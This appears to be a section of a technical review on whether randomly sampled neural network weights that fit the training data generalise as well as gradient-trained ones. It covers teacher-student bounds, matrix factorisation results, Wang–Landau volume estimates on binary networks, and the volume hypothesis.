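Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that guess and check generalises if a sufficiently narrow network could have produced the labels. They call this network the teacher, and the wider network with random weights the student. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student that guess and check returns has an error rate below ε if the number of training examples is greater than

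(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

Guess and check is equivalent to listing random students before looking at the data, then returning the first one that fits. A copy of the teacher appears after about 1/p entries on average, and it fits any training set, so the search rarely goes much further. A student with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, so roughly ln(1/p)/ε examples are enough to exclude all such students from the entries the search is likely to reach.

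Buzaglo and colleagues estimate p by counting. They let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A two-layer student copies the teacher if some of its hidden neurons have the teacher's weights and the rest have an output weight of zero. The rest can then have any input weights. In an example with 10 inputs, three possible values per weight and no bias terms, the teacher has 2 hidden neurons and the student has 100. Copying the teacher fixes only 120 of the student's 1,100 weights, so p is at least 3⁻¹²⁰. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem needs about 1,430 examples, while a standard bound that counts all 3¹¹⁰⁰ students needs about 12,100.

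Copying the teacher still fixes more parameters in a wider student, and how many more depends on the architecture. Suppose two neighbouring hidden layers have 10 neurons each in the teacher and 1,000 each in the student. In an ordinary network, copying the teacher fixes about 10,000 of the million weights between the layers. If each neuron also has a scaling parameter that can switch it off, copying fixes only about 2,100 parameters.

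For real data, nobody knows whether a narrow enough teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the 25% test error of ResNet50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet benchmark if there were a teacher with 5% as many channels per layer and about 159,000 parameters. They also prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights, which requires the teacher to classify the data with some margin. For Gaussian inputs, the measured margins were too small for this version to give any improvement.

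The theorem describes typical solutions. The share of solutions with a high error rate shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, but a training algorithm such as SGD could still be biased towards them.

### Matrix factorisation: worse with width, better with depth

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study guess and check in matrix factorisation, with linear and nonlinear activations. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the factors become wider, but better as the number of factors increases. They describe the width result as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent. Their experiments confirmed both effects.

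A calculation for two-by-two matrices shows why width can hurt in the linear case. Let W = W2·W1/√k, where k is the inner width and all the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In a rank-1 matrix, w11·w22 equals w12·w21, so three entries determine the fourth unless the entry diagonally opposite it is zero. In the random product, the correlation between w11·w22 and w12·w21 is exactly 1/k, which is 1 for k = 1 and 0.01 for k = 100. In the limit of large k, the four entries are independent Gaussians, so the observed entries give no information about the unseen one.

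The matrix from the first section has rows (1, 2) and (2, w), and we accept any draw that fits the three observed entries within a small tolerance. At k = 1, the accepted values of w are all close to 4, the value that gives the matrix rank 1. In the limit of large k, they scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as they would without any data.

Gradient descent can avoid this problem because, if the initial weights are small enough, it favours low rank even when the factors are wide. Small weights don't help guess and check, because shrinking all the random weights makes the product smaller but leaves the correlation at 1/k.

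Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices is close to rank 1 before any data are used. For two-by-two Gaussian matrices, each extra factor roughly halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger, so after ten factors the ratio is on the order of a thousandth. If some rank-1 matrix fits the data, most accepted draws should be close to a rank-1 solution. For 100-by-100 matrices, however, an extra factor reduces the ratio of the second singular value to the first by only about 0.5%, so a wide model needs far more factors for the same effect.

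Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar dependence on depth when they sampled diagonal linear networks with Gaussian weights. The true rule had a single nonzero coefficient. Networks of depth 2 and 3 generalised little better than those of depth 1, but much deeper ones seemed to do better.

### Estimating volumes for larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can estimate how many solutions have a given test accuracy without drawing random weights until some fit the data. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied molecular simulation algorithms to four learning tasks. Typical networks with a low training loss generally did better on test data than those found by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

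This seems to contradict the results of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the difference, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used more. To test this, they estimated volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples, using convolutional networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. The number of possible networks is then finite, although it is 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ for the smallest model.

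Their aim was to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the space of networks that starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q):

1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and compute A and Q for the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
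3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which makes later visits to that pair less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend most of its time at the pairs that contain the most networks. The rule in step 2 cancels this effect only if the estimates are proportional to the true counts, so equal numbers of visits indicate that the estimates are good. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks.

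Among networks that fit every training example, g peaks sharply at one test accuracy, and guess and check would almost always end near it. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of gradient-trained networks for three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark of clothing images. The table gives the average test accuracy over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

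| Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

As the training set grew, the average advantage of full-batch gradient descent fell from 26.8 percentage points to 13.6 and then to 10.7. The peak in g also became narrower, so the solutions differed less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

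The evidence that random sampling would eventually catch up is weaker than these figures suggest. Most of the decrease in SGD's advantage came between 30 and 300 examples, and from 300 to 600 the advantage grew in three of the six combinations. All the methods make fewer errors with more data, which by itself narrows the gap in percentage points. Based on these averages, random sampling makes about 1.6 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at all three training set sizes.

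The experiments were also small. The largest model had about 152,000 weights, and its longest run took 645 hours for 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues caution that their binary networks differ from typical networks, which have continuous weights.

The effects of width and depth on random search depend on the kind of model. The rows below summarise, in order, the experiments of Peleg and Hein, the theorems of Alexander and colleagues, and the estimates of Pakman and colleagues.

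| Model | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, fully connected networks and a small ResNet | Little change | Worse |
| Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Binary convolutional networks | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six comparisons |

The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that good solutions take up more volume in larger networks. The effect of network size has to be worked out for each architecture and distribution of random weights.

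### Equal accuracy does not mean the same solution

Even if random search generalised as well as gradient descent, it might find different solutions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. In that case, the volume hypothesis could explain why both methods predict well, but one would still need a norm, or the path of training, to explain which solution gradient descent reaches.

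The equation x1 + 2·x2 = 5 shows how guess-and-check differs from gradient descent. Suppose guess-and-check samples both unknowns from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accepts any point very close to the line of solutions. The accepted points are centred on (1, 2), where gradient descent from zero ends, but they scatter along the line with a standard deviation of 1. A single accepted point therefore usually differs from the gradient descent solution, although the average of many is close to it.

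Some versions of the volume hypothesis make a claim about training itself. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) combine the claim that the architecture gives simple functions more volume with the claim that the optimiser is sensitive to volume when it selects among low-loss solutions. They found that networks which overfit have smaller regions of similar behaviour around them, which is consistent with both claims. Mingard and colleagues had argued earlier that SGD behaves much like random sampling, but Peleg and Hein point out that this argument relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

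Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested whether volume explains why training on a small data set misses better solutions. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes, then measured the region of low loss around each network using only the smallest data set. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the networks trained on more data made better predictions but had much smaller regions around them. Better solutions therefore exist even for the small data set, but a search that favours large volumes is unlikely to find them. In spiral classification and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found the solution with the smaller region. The volumes are rough estimates from 500 random directions, and they leave out any part of a region that a straight line from the trained network cannot reach without crossing higher loss.

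Training can also do worse than random search. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied grokking, the delayed generalisation described in the previous section, and found that typical solutions generalised better than those where gradient-based optimisers first became trapped. They compared this to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass instead of settling into a more stable state. Their optimiser, based on Wang–Landau sampling, removed the delay without constraining the weights and found solutions that generalised despite having a large norm.
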